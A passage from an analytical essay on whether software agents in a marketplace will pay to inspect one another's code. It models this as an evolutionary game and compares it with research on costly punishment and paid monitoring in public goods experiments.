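In this mixture, agents average 0.3 less than the 2 they would all get if everyone cooperated and nobody inspected. Inspection accounts for only a ninth of the shortfall, since a third of the agents give up 0.1 each. The rest comes from deals with defectors. If slightly more than a third of the agents kept inspecting after the last defector had gone, defecting would remain unprofitable and the average payoff would be about 1.97 per deal, about 0.27 more than in the mixture. But with no defectors to find, the inspectors would get 1.9 while the others got 2, so the inspectors'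 share would shrink under the replicator dynamics.

### Why the mixture doesn't last

Even the mixture with 10% defectors lasts only if nothing disturbs it. The table shows a population moving away from that mixture, still with k = 0.1. Each row gives the shares of the three strategies, the resulting payoffs, and the strategies that earn more than the average and therefore grow.

| Inspectors / unconditional cooperators / defectors | Inspector's payoff | Unconditional cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff | Growing |
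|---|---|---|---|---|
| **60% / 38% / 2%** | 1.86 | 1.94 | 1.14 | Unconditional cooperators |
| **20% / 78% / 2%** | 1.86 | 1.94 | 2.34 | Unconditional cooperators and defectors |
| **20% / 50% / 30%** | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.5 | Inspectors and defectors |
| **50% / 20% / 30%** | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | Inspectors and unconditional cooperators |
| **3% / 2% / 95%** | 0 | −0.85 | 0.06 | Defectors |

In the first row, so many agents inspect that defectors do badly and almost disappear. Inspectors then lose ground to unconditional cooperators, which get the same protection without bearing k. By the second row, too few inspectors are left to deter anyone, but they still do worse than unconditional cooperators because only 2% of partners defect. Inspectors start to gain on unconditional cooperators only once defectors exceed 10%, and by then defectors may already be spreading fast.

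If inspectors recover in time, the population passes through the fourth row and returns to something like the first. But each cycle takes it further from the mixture where it began. The usual test approximates the dynamics close to that mixture by a 2 × 2 matrix, which here has determinant uk and trace 2k/3. Since both are positive, any small deviation grows. With k = 0.1 the population spirals outwards, and each turn multiplies a small deviation by about 2.4.

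The spiral cannot settle into a repeating cycle, because replicator dynamics with only three strategies cannot produce an isolated cycle that attracts nearby populations. Almost every population that starts with all three strategies therefore ends in universal defection, where everyone gets 0. The exceptions are populations that start exactly at the mixture and those on a single path leading to a population of inspectors and defectors, which the slightest disturbance would destroy.

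Once defectors have taken over, inspectors cannot easily restore cooperation. An inspector among defectors gets 2 only when it meets another inspector, and it loses k to inspection in every deal. If i is the inspectors' share of the population, an inspector averages 2i − k, while defectors get 0. Inspectors therefore spread only if their share is already above k/2, which is 5% when k is 0.1. A lone inspector does worse than the defectors around it, just as Alice does worse if she simulates an assistant that always steals.

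A small k slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. Once defectors are practically gone, the ratio of inspectors to unconditional cooperators shrinks at rate k. If k is 0.1, the ratio takes 22 time units in the model to fall from 1:1 to 1:9. If k is 0.01, it takes 220, and players who looked only at their current payoffs would see hardly any change in the meantime.

These results depend on inspectors being tolerant. A strict inspector, which refuses to deal with agents that would cooperate with a defector, would take away the unconditional cooperators' advantage.

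### Tit for tat

Evolutionary theorists have for decades studied a similar population in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where players using tit for tat inspect their partners by remembering each partner's last move. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) compares these players with those who always cooperate and those who always defect. Its model subtracts c from the payoff of tit for tat to account for the resources that remembering takes.

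Tit for tat loses only the first round to a defector, while an unconditional cooperator loses every round. With the payoffs used here and n rounds against each partner, tit for tat saves n − 1 for each defector it meets, so it does better than unconditional cooperation only if d(n − 1) is greater than c. If partners play ten rounds and c is 0.9, more than one player in ten must defect. Like the inspector's condition, this one fails when defectors become rare.

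Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, studied these three strategies in a finite population where players occasionally mutate, switching to a strategy at random. Universal defection is the game's only strict Nash equilibrium, meaning the only one in which a player who switched strategy would always do worse. The population still cycled repeatedly from defectors to tit for tat, then to unconditional cooperators, and back to defectors. Surprisingly, it could spend almost all of its time at tit for tat.

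The difference comes from chance and mutation, which the basic replicator dynamics leave out. In a population of 100 defectors with k = 0.1, inspectors earn more than defectors once there are six inspectors. A group below the threshold always shrinks in an infinite population, but in a finite one a few mutations and some luck can produce six inspectors, after which selection favours them.

The result about time spent at tit for tat is encouraging for inspectors, but it doesn't show that a population of real agents would be safe. A cycle that spends most of its time in cooperation still passes through periods when nearly everyone defects, and the agents' owners may not be willing to wait for lucky mutants to end them. The cycles may also be irregular. In *Chaos and the evolution of cooperation*, Nowak and Sigmund (1993) found that populations of similarly simple strategies can swing between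 high and low cooperation in ways that look unpredictable, and that small but repeated invasions by mutants can change how the whole population develops.

### Programs that read for free

The program populations of Duclaux and colleagues, all of which ended in full cooperation, show what happens when k is zero. In 1,000 runs from random mixtures of the eight programs, the survivors were:

| Programs left at the end | Number of runs |
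|---|---|
| **CooperateBot, DupocBot and TitForTatBot** | 955 |
| **DupocBot and TitForTatBot** | 30 |
| **DupocBot alone** | 8 |
| **CooperateBot and DupocBot** | 7 |

DupocBot survived every time, with a final share of at least 15%. The three survivors earn the same from one another but differ in how well they resist invasion. DefectBot and two other programs can invade a population of CooperateBots. In the outcomes that Duclaux and colleagues list, TitForTatBot cooperates with exactly those programs that cooperate with CooperateBot. This protects it from DefectBot but not from OBot, which cooperates with CooperateBot and defects on TitForTatBot. No program in the library can earn more against a population of DupocBots than DupocBot does.

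Their list of equilibria contains the same one-third threshold as the three-strategy population. In a fully cooperative equilibrium with only CooperateBot and DupocBot, DupocBot has a probability of at least one third. If TitForTatBot is also present, DupocBot's probability can fall to one ninth, but TitForTatBot's is then two ninths. Programs that refuse to cooperate with DefectBot always make up at least a third of the total.

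Nothing pushes the population towards that limit when reading is free. If each reading reduced DupocBot's payoff, the population would move towards the limit as CooperateBot gained on DupocBot, until DefectBot could invade. The stability that Duclaux and colleagues found is therefore weak evidence about agents whose payoffs fall substantially when they inspect others.

Two of their further checks suggest how much the lost payoff might matter. In one, they added two programs, each written to defect on one particular program and cooperate with all others. One of these, DupocTrollBot, targets DupocBot. It cooperates even with DefectBot, so DefectBot earns 3 from it where DupocBot earns 0. With these programs added, 975 of the 1,000 populations reached full cooperation, but 23 were still at full defection when the simulation ended. In the other check, they reversed their assumption about the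 two pairings whose outcome nobody has been able to prove. Then 959 populations reached full cooperation and 41 were still at full defection.

These populations were stuck because DupocBot had become very rare. When rare, it gains almost only from meeting copies of itself, so it spreads extremely slowly. It still spreads, because reading doesn't lower its payoff and so there is no minimum share it needs in order to grow. If reading lowered its payoff by k, DupocBot would face the same problem as the inspectors above. With a share below about k/2, it would shrink, and the population would stay at full defection permanently.

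### Newcomers

Defectors become rare only if no new ones arrive. In an open marketplace anyone can submit a new program, and some of those programs will cheat. An agent that deals mostly with newcomers may therefore have good reason to inspect, even if its established partners are all honest.

A steady supply of defectors can even stabilise the three-strategy population. If newcomers, all of them defectors, replace a fraction μ of the population per unit of time, the shares stop changing when the share of inspectors, i, is 1/3 + μ/(3k) and the share of defectors, d, is still k. (In one unit of time, a strategy that keeps earning 1 more than the average grows by a factor of about 2.7.) When k is 0.1 and μ is 2%, 40% of agents inspect, 50% cooperate unconditionally and 10% defect. In this mixture, the newcomers raise the share of inspectors at the expense of unconditional cooperators and leave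 the share of defectors unchanged.

For k = 0.1, the population returns to such a mixture after a small disturbance as long as μ is above about 0.8%. The arriving defectors keep d from falling close to zero, so inspectors never spend long finding nothing and becoming rarer relative to unconditional cooperators. These figures, too, follow from the payoffs and have no published source. But if too many agents defect to begin with, universal defection remains stable, since none of the newcomers inspect.

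Universal defection can lose its stability if some newcomers inspect. When each newcomer picks one of the three strategies at random and k is again 0.1, this happens once μ exceeds about 0.4%, because enough inspectors then arrive by chance to push their share past the point at which they earn more than defectors. Up to about 1.6%, the population keeps moving through the cycle that Imhof and colleagues describe. Above that, a mixture of all three strategies becomes stable. *Landscape and flux for quantifying global stability and dynamics of game theory* (2017), which adds mutation to the replicator dynamics for costly tit for tat, describes the same effect, in which players who mutate into tit for tat help unconditional cooperators to prevail.

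Inspecting a newcomer also costs less per deal the longer the newcomer stays. If one inspection covers n deals with the same partner, it costs k/n per deal and is worthwhile whenever d exceeds k/n. With k = 0.1 and ten deals, one defector in a hundred partners is enough to cover the cost. This holds only if the partner doesn't change its program between deals. Kovařík and colleagues raise the possibility of such changes as one of the problems with shared source code.

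There is some evidence that agents shift to inspecting less often. The programs that Kimi K2 wrote in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment soon read much less of their opponents' code, but Kimi K2 could look at the opponent's previous program each time it wrote a new one. Another model, GPT-4o, judged that only 9.9% of the later programs showed no sign of reacting to that previous program. Much of the inspecting seems to have moved from the programs, which would have to do it during play, to Kimi K2, which did it once before each new game. Reading was free in the experiment, but the same division of labour would save on k where reading isn't free.

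### Errors

Honest agents' mistakes can keep inspection worthwhile even when nobody means to cheat. Suppose that 6% of honest programs contain a bug that makes them fail to deliver, and that k is 0.05. An inspector that spots the bug in the code avoids a loss of 1 in 6% of its deals. This saves it an average of 0.06 per deal, which is more than k even if d is zero. Organisations that pay checkers sometimes plant faults to create the same incentive. Random failures after the inspection don't create it, because reading the code would not have revealed them.

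Mistakes hurt tit-for-tat players more. If one of two such players defects by accident, the other copies the defection in the next round, the first copies that one, and so on. Each then gets 3 and −1 in alternate rounds, an average of 1 instead of the 2 they would get from mutual cooperation. An inspector that can tell from the code that a defection was an accident, not a policy, doesn't have to retaliate. Errors therefore make reading code more valuable compared with relying on past moves, though they also increase the number of deals in which there is something to find.

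The inspector's own errors have a different effect. Suppose an inspector recognises a defector with probability a and otherwise cooperates with it by mistake. Each inspection then prevents an average loss of ad instead of d, so the return to inspecting equals its cost, k, when d = k/a. Defectors are also caught less often, so it takes a larger share of inspectors, 1/(3a), to stop them from spreading. If inspectors miss one defector in five and k is 0.1, the mixture in which all three strategies earn the same has 12.5% defectors instead of 10%, and about 42% inspectors instead of a third.

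Lowering the inspection cost k and making inspections more accurate both reduce the number of defectors in the mixture. Lowering k leaves the share of inspectors unchanged, while greater accuracy allows a smaller share to do the same work. This calculation ignores false alarms, in which an inspector turns away a partner that would have cooperated. A method that catches more defectors by turning away more partners of every kind could easily prevent more good deals than it saves.

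## How inspection compares with costly punishment

Leaving inspection to others closely resembles a problem in the theory of punishment. Someone who makes a sacrifice to punish cheats also protects people who never punish anybody, so each person would rather leave the punishing to somebody else. Social scientists and biologists have studied this problem since around 1980 and have found several solutions. Whether these also work for inspection depends on when punishers and inspectors make their sacrifices and what they get in return.

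### The second-order problem

In 1965, the economist Mancur Olson argued that self-interested people in large groups won't work for a common goal unless they get a separate reward for taking part or a penalty for staying away. Oliver (1980), in *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action*, asked why anyone would supply these rewards and penalties. A worker who threatens strikebreakers makes the strike more likely to succeed, which benefits every worker. Making the threat therefore provides a public good, and workers who threaten nobody can free ride on it.

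In Oliver's model, people threaten punishment if they gain more from the extra cooperation than they lose by making the threat. This can happen even when cooperating alone isn't worthwhile, because one threat may change many people's behaviour. Others may also reward the people who apply the pressure. Fund-raising campaigns, for example, give business leaders lunches and thank-you notices in newspapers for getting their employees to donate.

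Oliver also pointed out a difference between rewards and punishments that earlier writers had missed. If 90 people in a group of 100 cooperate, rewarding every cooperator requires 90 rewards, while punishing every defector requires only 10 punishments. If everyone cooperates, the threat of punishment is enough. But enforcement can become irregular. If a group needs 90% of its members to cooperate and expects more than that to do so anyway, punishing the rest isn't worthwhile, so the enforcers stop. More members then defect, until cooperation falls so low that enforcement is worthwhile again. Oliver sees such cycles in law enforcement and in the immunisation of schoolchildren. Inspectors become more and less common in a similar cycle.

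In 1986 the psychologist Toshio Yamagishi published an experiment in *The Provision of a Sanctioning System as a Public Good*. According to Ramalingam's *An individualistic approach to institution formation* (2014), its subjects could voluntarily fund an institution that imposed sanctions. They were therefore tempted to leave both the original public good and the sanctions to others.

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson added an evolutionary argument in 1992, which Henrich and Boyd (2001) summarise. If punishers gain more from punishing than they lose by it, they will increase at first, but they can never exceed a modest frequency, because cooperators who don't punish enjoy the same protection without those losses. Boyd and Richerson's solution was to punish those who fail to punish as well. But somebody must then punish those who neglect that duty, and so on without end. One strategy can cover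 all these levels by punishing anybody who fails in any duty, including the duty to punish. Such a strategy can enforce a harmful rule just as well as a useful one, which is why their paper is titled *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*.

### Punishment in the laboratory

Most experiments on punishment use a public goods game. In a typical version, four players receive 20 units of money each, and every unit that a player pays into a common pool returns 0.4 units to each player. Paying in a unit therefore costs the player 0.6 but gives the other three 1.2 between them. If all four pay in everything, each ends up with 32 instead of 20, but any one player would earn more by paying in nothing while the others pay.

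The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter added a second stage to this game in experiments published in 2000 and 2002. After contributing, players learned what each member of their group had contributed and could then pay to reduce any member's earnings. Standard economic theory predicts that nobody will pay for this when the players never meet again, because the punisher loses money and only strangers benefit from the target's better behaviour.

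People punished others even though it cost them money. *Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment* (Chen, Szolnoki and Perc, 2014) summarises the results. Without punishment, contributions quickly fell to almost nothing. With punishment, they rose to nearly everything the players had, even when the players knew they would never meet again. In one treatment with punishment, 82.5% of the players contributed their whole endowment. But average income was usually lower in rounds with punishment, because punishing took money from both the punisher and the punished.

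These results show that many people will provide a second-order public good at a loss, at least in a laboratory. Guala (2010), in *Reciprocity*, accepts the laboratory findings but argues that the ethnographic and historical evidence doesn't show that communities outside the laboratory maintain cooperation through costly punishment. The results also seem unlikely to apply to software agents. Chen and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that people punish partly out of emotion. A program doesn't get angry at a cheat, so it will punish at a loss only if its owner wants it to.

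### Peer punishment and pool punishment

Peer punishers pay each time they punish a defector, as Fehr and Gächter's subjects did. Pool punishers pay into a fund in advance, whether or not anyone defects, much as taxpayers pay for a police force. Yamagishi's subjects were closer to pool punishers because they funded an institution.

A player who contributes to the public good but not to the punishment fund saves the fee but gets the same protection as those who pay it. Sasaki, Uchida and Chen (2015), in *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods*, use replicator dynamics to show that such players always do better than pool punishers if the fund fines only defectors. The punishers disappear, and if participation is compulsory and there are no rewards, everyone ends up defecting.

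Sigmund, De Silva, Traulsen and Hauert showed in 2010 that pool punishment can last, and can even displace peer punishment, if people who don't pay into the fund are also punished. These people are easy to find because the fees are due before the game begins. In the model by Sasaki and colleagues, each payment into the fund increases the fine on everyone who hasn't paid. So if four players in a group of five have paid, the fifth does better to pay too, provided each of the four payments adds more than a quarter of the fee to the fine.

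Even then, pool punishment has trouble getting started. A few pool punishers among many defectors contribute to a fund too small to change anyone's behaviour, just as a few inspectors among defectors find almost nobody to cooperate with. In the same model, a temporary reward fund solves this by paying cooperators, with an extra share for those who also support punishment. Once the pool punishers take over, the reward fund is no longer needed and disappears.

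In *Democratic decisions establish stable authorities that overcome the paradox of second-order punishment*, Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues tested pool punishment on 125 first-year biology students at the University of Kiel, who played in groups of five. In each round, a student could sit out for a fixed €0.40 or take part. Participants chose whether to pay a tax for a punishing authority and whether to contribute to the public good. A single taxpayer was enough to establish the authority. The groups played under two rules, one that punished only those who didn't contribute and one that also punished those who didn't pay the tax.

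| | Only non-contributors punished | Tax evaders punished too |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of players who contributed** | 61.4% | 96.5% |
| **Average earnings per round** | €0.63 | €0.86 |

The students then chose between the rules for 15 more rounds. Fifteen groups set the rule for all of these rounds by majority vote at the start, and 12 of them chose to punish tax evaders. In the other ten groups, each student chose a rule every round and played only with those who had chosen the same one. In eight of these groups, most students at first preferred the rule that spared tax evaders, although all ten groups had earned more under the stricter one. Questionnaires suggested that they hoped everyone would play fair without it. Some later changed their minds, and the share of students paying the tax rose from 18.4% in the first five rounds to 55.6% in the last five. Even so, students in these ten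 groups averaged only €0.64 per round, against €0.86 in the groups that had voted. People may therefore accept a duty to support enforcement more readily if it binds everyone else too.

### Pool punishment among neighbours

In the models so far, everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Perc (2012), in *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders*, instead placed the players on a square lattice, where they play with their neighbours and imitate them. A pool punisher contributes to the public good and pays a fee of 1 into the punishment fund. Defectors pay a fine, and second-order free riders, who contribute but don't pay the fee, pay a fixed fraction of that fine.

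In one series of simulations, second-order free riders were fined half the full amount. When the full fine was 1.99, they lost 0.995, slightly less than the fee, and eventually replaced all the punishers. When it was 2.01, they lost 1.005 and died out. Some defectors survived in both cases. Where the punishers won and fines were high enough, the fund could cover its expenses with up to half of all players defecting. Perc found that the fund could never cover its expenses where second-order free riders survived, and concluded that they endanger punishment more than defectors do.

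That conclusion depends on how the fines work. In his model they fall on every free rider, whether or not any punishers are nearby or the fund can cover the expense. The difference in payoff between a punisher and a second-order free rider is therefore the same everywhere, so one type always eliminates the other. Perc acknowledges that this partly conflicts with experience, since the two types can coexist in real life, and many governments keep functioning despite some tax evasion. The simulations support the claim that the fine for not paying must exceed the fee more strongly than the claim that a fund can't survive if anyone doesn't pay.

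### What punishing and inspecting cost

An inspector, like a pool punisher, pays its cost before knowing whether it faces a defector. But unlike any punisher in these models, it also avoids being cheated. The table below shows how this affects payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far. In this example, a peer punisher cooperates with everyone and pays 0.3 for each defector it meets, a pool punisher also cooperates and pays 0.1 per deal in advance, and the inspection cost k is 0.1. Defectors can't tell who inspects, and nobody fines those who don't pay into the pool. Each figure is the difference from what an unconditional cooperator earns per deal. These and the other calculations below come from the game's payoffs, not from a published study.

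| Share of defectors | Peer punisher | Pool punisher | Inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| **1%** | −0.003 | −0.1 | −0.09 |
| **10%** | −0.03 | −0.1 | 0 |
| **20%** | −0.06 | −0.1 | +0.1 |

A peer punisher that meets a defector loses 1 in the deal and another 0.3 by punishing. An inspector finds the defector in time and loses neither. If 20% of partners defect, avoiding the loss in the deal saves the inspector an average of 0.2 per deal, twice the 0.1 it gives up by inspecting. If 1% defect, it saves only 0.01 and ends up 0.09 per deal behind the unconditional cooperator, 30 times the peer punisher's shortfall of 0.003. The inspector does worse than the peer punisher whenever fewer than about 7.7% of partners defect.

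Because of these differences, peer punishers disappear much more slowly than inspectors while defectors are rare. If defectors stay at 1%, the replicator dynamics take about 730 time units to reduce peer punishers from one for every unconditional cooperator to one for every nine, but only about 24 to reduce inspectors that far.

Inspectors have the advantage once defectors become common. Suppose that punishment takes 3 from a defector, the same amount that a defector loses when an inspector refuses to cooperate with it. Either method then makes defecting unprofitable if a third of the population uses it. If that share falls to 20%, with 50% unconditional cooperators and 30% defectors, inspectors earn 1.3, as before, which is enough for their share to grow. Peer punishers in their place would earn 1.01, less than anyone else. They earn less than unconditional cooperators as long as there is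 a single defector to punish, so their share can't recover without help from outside the model.

Punishment also lowers the players' combined payoff more than inspection does. When a defector cheats a cooperator, the two together still gain 2. Punishing then takes 3 from the defector and 0.3 from the punisher, which leaves the pair with a loss of 1.3. If an inspector refuses to cooperate instead, the pair loses only the 0.1 that the inspector gives up to inspect. Oliver adds that the targets of punishment often become hostile and retaliate, which increases the punisher's losses.

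### When punishers do gain

The table assumes that a punisher never meets the same defector again. *When Punishment Pays* (2013) analyses repeated games between the same players and finds that punishing often benefits the punisher, because the target may cooperate with the punisher later. With the payoffs used here, the punisher gets 2 from the next deal if the target starts cooperating, instead of the 0 it would get by refusing to cooperate with a defector. Punishing lowers the punisher's payoff by 0.3, so it is worthwhile if it has more than a 15% chance of leading to at least one cooperative deal.

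So punishers can gain privately, as inspectors do, but only if punishing changes the defector's behaviour and the two meet again. An inspector avoids a loss in the current deal even if the defector never changes, which favours inspection in markets where agents rarely meet twice. In small, stable groups, punishment can also leave the punisher better off, though each member might still prefer somebody else to do it.

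### Recognising free riders when nobody defects

Second-order free riders must be identified before they can be penalised, which is difficult when peer punishment has succeeded. If everyone cooperates, nobody has an occasion to punish, so punishers behave identically to unconditional cooperators, who never punish. Sasaki, Uchida and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of sanctioning systems and opting out of games of life*, point out that the shares of the two types then change only by chance, which biologists call neutral drift. The number of punishers may fall unnoticed until there are too few to stop the next defector.

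The risk of losing deterrence by chance is considerable. Suppose that 40% of a population are punishers, that deterrence requires a third, and that only chance changes their share. The probability that their share falls to a third before they take over the whole population is then about 90%, because the expected share stays at 40% under neutral drift.

Sasaki and colleagues add that keeping a few defectors may therefore help to preserve cooperation, since punishers and non-punishers then behave differently. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, however, the defectors' only immediate effect would be to make punishers earn less than unconditional cooperators. Their presence would help punishers only if somebody also penalised the cooperators who don't punish. Inspectors benefit more directly, because every remaining defector makes inspecting more valuable.

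Pool punishment reveals who isn't contributing even when nobody defects, because the fee is still due. Inspection falls between peer and pool punishment. Records of past deals don't show who inspects until defectors appear, but code does, so an agent that reads its partners' code could refuse to cooperate with those that don't inspect. Unlike spotting an unpaid fee, however, reading the code costs k, so only an agent that already inspects can find out who else does.

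When there are no defectors, inspectors decline steadily, whereas peer punishers drift randomly and can last a long time by luck. For inspectors to persist, something must offset the inspection cost k.

### Who pays for watching

In most models of punishment, and usually in public goods experiments, punishers already know who defected. Fehr and Gächter told their subjects what each member of the group had contributed, and the authority in Hilbe and colleagues' experiment automatically punished everyone the rule covered. In Perc's lattice model, the fines reach every free rider. None of these studies can therefore show whether anyone would pay to find out who defected.

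The assumption is reasonable for a deal between two traders. A buyer whose goods don't arrive knows without investigating that the seller defected, and can punish afterwards. An inspector can't wait to find out this way, because it needs to know before deciding whether to deliver its own goods. In a larger group, even punishers may need to investigate, because a shortfall in the shared pool shows that somebody held back money but not who.

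Oliver mentions the cost of detecting violators only in passing, as part of the total cost of enforcement. This cost weakens her argument that punishment costs little once cooperation spreads. Suppose that watching each of 100 people costs 0.1 and that punishing each violator costs 0.3. With ten violators, enforcement costs 13. With none, it still costs 10, because the enforcer has to check everyone to learn that there is nobody to punish. If detection were free, going from ten violators to none would reduce the cost from 3 to zero.

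Economists sometimes use "monitoring" for something closer to punishment. In the simulations in Carpenter's *Punishing free-riders* (2006), punishers search their group for free riders but pay only for the sanctions they impose, not for the search. Carpenter did vary how much of the group each punisher could see. In the accompanying experiment with people, larger groups contributed at least as much as smaller ones as long as members could observe each other, but contributions fell when he made observation harder. Punishment therefore depends on information that somebody has to supply, even though it is free in the usual models.

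If a peer punisher had to pay k to identify defectors as well as 0.3 to punish each one, it would lose 0.103 per deal when 1% of players are defectors and 0.16 when 20% are. It would always do worse than an inspector that paid the same k and used the information to avoid being cheated.

### Are the costs too small to matter?

Some researchers think the second-order problem is less serious than it looks, because punishers lose little once defectors are rare. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, observe that a cooperator's disadvantage relative to a defector stays the same as defectors become rare, while a punisher's disadvantage relative to other cooperators shrinks. When punishers are common, selection against them is then so weak that slow competition between groups can preserve punishment, even in groups too large for such competition to preserve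 cooperation without punishment. Henrich and Boyd argue that a weak tendency to copy the majority can also preserve punishment. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, reduce punishers' losses further by letting them act only some of the time.

This reasoning is convincing for peer punishment, as the figure of 0.003 in the table illustrates, but much weaker for inspection. At 1% defectors, the tendency to copy others would have to offset a disadvantage of 0.09, which rises to 0.1 as the remaining defectors disappear. Inspecting only some of the time reduces this disadvantage but doesn't remove it. If every agent inspected a random third of its deals, that would be just enough to deter defectors who couldn't tell when an inspection was coming. But even with no defectors left to catch, each agent would still lose about 0.033 per deal, which it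 could save by leaving the inspections to others. Punishers lose nothing when there is nobody to punish, no matter how often they would have punished.

Chen and colleagues extend the idea of occasional punishment with a model in which chance decides which cooperators have to punish in a given round, and those chosen share the cost. Once enough players cooperate, this can sustain full cooperation even when the cost of punishing is high. But every cooperator is subject to the same draw, so nobody can opt out permanently. In their lattice simulations where some cooperators were permanent punishers and others never punished, the defectors won. Taking turns at inspecting could likewise spread k fairly among agents, but it wouldn't give any of them a reason to take their turn.

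The objection does succeed against inspection if k is tiny. With k = 0.003, an inspector's payoff is never more than 0.003 below an unconditional cooperator's. Comparing two texts might have a k that small, but searching for long proofs or asking a language model to reason through a program may not, particularly when the deal itself is small.

Experiments with people also suggest that the size of a second-order cost matters. In *Cultural evolution in the laboratory* (2025), members of groups of ten initially contributed about 45 cents each on average. When punishing cost 1 cent, contributions stayed high through successive generations of participants. At 2 cents, they dipped and recovered after three or four generations, but at 5 cents, they had fallen to a fairly low level after nine generations. Kamei, Putterman and Tyran similarly found in *Civic Engagement as a Second-Order Public Good*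 that people kept up a system of sanctions when contributing to it cost little compared with the benefits of the public good it protected.

These findings give some reason to expect that people would also pay for cheap inspection, even when it earns them less than it costs. But people who pay to inspect may well find nothing. Punishment experiments can't show how people react to that, because someone who pays to punish already knows there is a culprit.

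## Whether people pay to observe one another

In a few experiments, people could pay to find out who the culprit was. Nicklisch, Putterman and Thöni (2019) report the most detailed one in *Trigger-Happy or Precisionist?*, with 240 participants, mostly undergraduates at the University of Hamburg. In earlier experiments, players had seen each other's contributions only through an unreliable signal. They still punished, and often punished people who had contributed, so punishment raised cooperation less and sometimes reduced it. Nicklisch and colleagues offered players a better signal at a price to test whether they minded punishing the wrong person, since those who didn't mind wouldn't pay for it.

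### Accuracy for sale

Participants played in 60 groups of four that stayed together for 20 periods. At the start of each period, every player received 22 units and could buy zero, one or two steps of accuracy. Players then contributed up to 20 units to a common pool, with the same returns as in the typical public goods game. Afterward, each player saw a figure for each other player's contribution and could punish the others, paying 1 unit to take away 3.

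For players who had bought nothing, each figure was correct half the time and otherwise a random wrong number. Buying one step of accuracy raised the chance of a correct figure to 75%, and buying two raised it to 100%. The experimenters reshuffled the players' labels every period, so nobody could track anyone else from one period to the next.

A step cost 0.2 units in half of the groups and 1 unit in the other half. At each price, half of the groups learned before contributing who had bought accuracy (public purchases), and the other half never learned it (private purchases).

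Like inspectors, buyers pay before they know whether there is anything to find. But the information arrives after they have contributed, so they can use it only to punish. A selfish player who reasons backwards from the last period would never punish and so would never buy.

The table gives the averages per player and period.

| | Steps bought (0 to 2) | Contribution (0 to 20) | Punishment points |
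|---|---|---|---|
| **Low price, public** | 1.18 | 15.30 | 0.76 |
| **Low price, private** | 1.04 | 14.73 | 1.01 |
| **High price, public** | 0.47 | 9.35 | 0.76 |
| **High price, private** | 0.62 | 12.72 | 1.50 |

Almost everyone who bought anything bought both steps, so an average of 1.18 steps means that nearly 60% of players bought full accuracy in a typical period, and an average of 0.47 means that about a quarter did. Full accuracy cost about 2% of a player's 22 units at the low price and 9% at the high price. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far, an inspection cost k of 0.1 is 5% of what a cooperative deal yields, which is between those two shares.

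Price clearly affected purchases (p < 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce such a difference less than once in a thousand times). Public and private purchases did not differ significantly at either price (p = 0.25 at the low price and 0.18 at the high one). A regression suggests that publicity affected purchases less favourably at the high price than at the low one, but this result is significant only at the weak 10% level.

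Contributions depended on price only where purchases were public. In those groups, they fell from 15.30 to 9.35 at the higher price (p = 0.003). The fall from 14.73 to 12.72 in the private groups could easily be chance (p = 0.33). At the high price, public groups contributed less than private ones, but again the difference is only weakly significant (p = 0.07).

### All or nothing

Nicklisch and colleagues consider two reasons for buying accuracy. The first is to save money on punishment. Suppose an enforcer wants everyone to contribute 20 units and wants to deter free riding as cheaply as possible. If the signal is poor, some free riders will look like contributors, so the enforcer has to punish more harshly. The enforcer will also waste some punishment on contributors who look like free riders. Greater accuracy reduces both expenses, but the second step saves less than the first. If there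 is one such enforcer for every selfish player, the first step saves about 1.4 units and the second about 0.7, by their formula. The enforcer should therefore buy both steps at a price of 0.2 but only one at a price of 1.

The second reason is that people dislike punishing the wrong person or letting the guilty one go. Each step reduces error by 25 percentage points, so someone who thinks the first step is worth its price will think the second is too.

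In all four treatments, players bought one step significantly less often than either two or none. This favours the second reason, especially at the high price, where the first would often have led players to stop after one step. Reporting the study in the *Journal of Public Economics*, Nicklisch, Putterman and Thöni (2021) described the preference for full accuracy as a matter of taste. A general liking for certainty would produce the same pattern, and the experiment cannot be used to distinguish the two.

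Players who bought no information punished somebody in 14.3% of periods, compared with 44.7% for buyers. In *The Demand for Mutual Monitoring*, Goeschl and Jarke also varied the price of information before punishment, and some of their subjects never punished anyone.

Better information didn't always make punishment fairer. Some buyers in Hamburg punished players who had contributed more than they themselves had, particularly at the high price. Nicklisch and colleagues suggest that low contributors may have been taking revenge on those they thought had punished them.

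### A third-order public good

Punishing free riders is a second-order public good. Nicklisch and colleagues call monitoring a third-order public good, because accurate information improves the punishment. If other group members buy information and use it to punish free riders, a player benefits from a more cooperative group without paying for the information or the punishment.

The payoffs fit this description. A group that always bought full accuracy would realise an estimated 44 percentage points more of the possible gains from cooperation than a group that never bought any. Within groups, however, players who bought more accuracy tended to earn less than the others. The estimate for groups may be too high, because players chose how much accuracy to buy and cooperative people may buy more.

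Making purchases public can either encourage or discourage them. A known buyer warns the others that free riding may be punished, which gives players a reason to buy publicly. In the public groups, players contributed about 1.4 units more for each additional step the other members had bought on average, after allowing for earlier contributions and punishment. But players who know that others are already watching can save their money and rely on them. A public purchase may also create an expectation that the buyer will punish. Nicklisch and colleagues suspect that at the high price some players found buying and punishing too expensive together and avoided both.

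These effects may have cancelled out, so the lack of a clear difference between public and private purchases doesn't show that publicity has no effect. The comparison also isn't a clean test of free riding. All four players chose their purchases at the same time, so those in the public groups could see who had bought only after making their own choice. These players could learn from earlier periods how many buyers to expect, but players in the private groups could also guess that someone else would buy.

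Public groups also seem to have punished members for not monitoring. Players received 0.14 fewer punishment points from the others for each monitoring step they bought, holding their contributions constant. The effect is small, but players were not instructed to punish this way.

### Twenty periods

Average purchases fell by 27% between the first and second halves of the experiment, from 0.96 steps to 0.70, and they fell more steeply at the high price. Punishment fell by 50%, while contributions rose a little at first and then stayed fairly steady.

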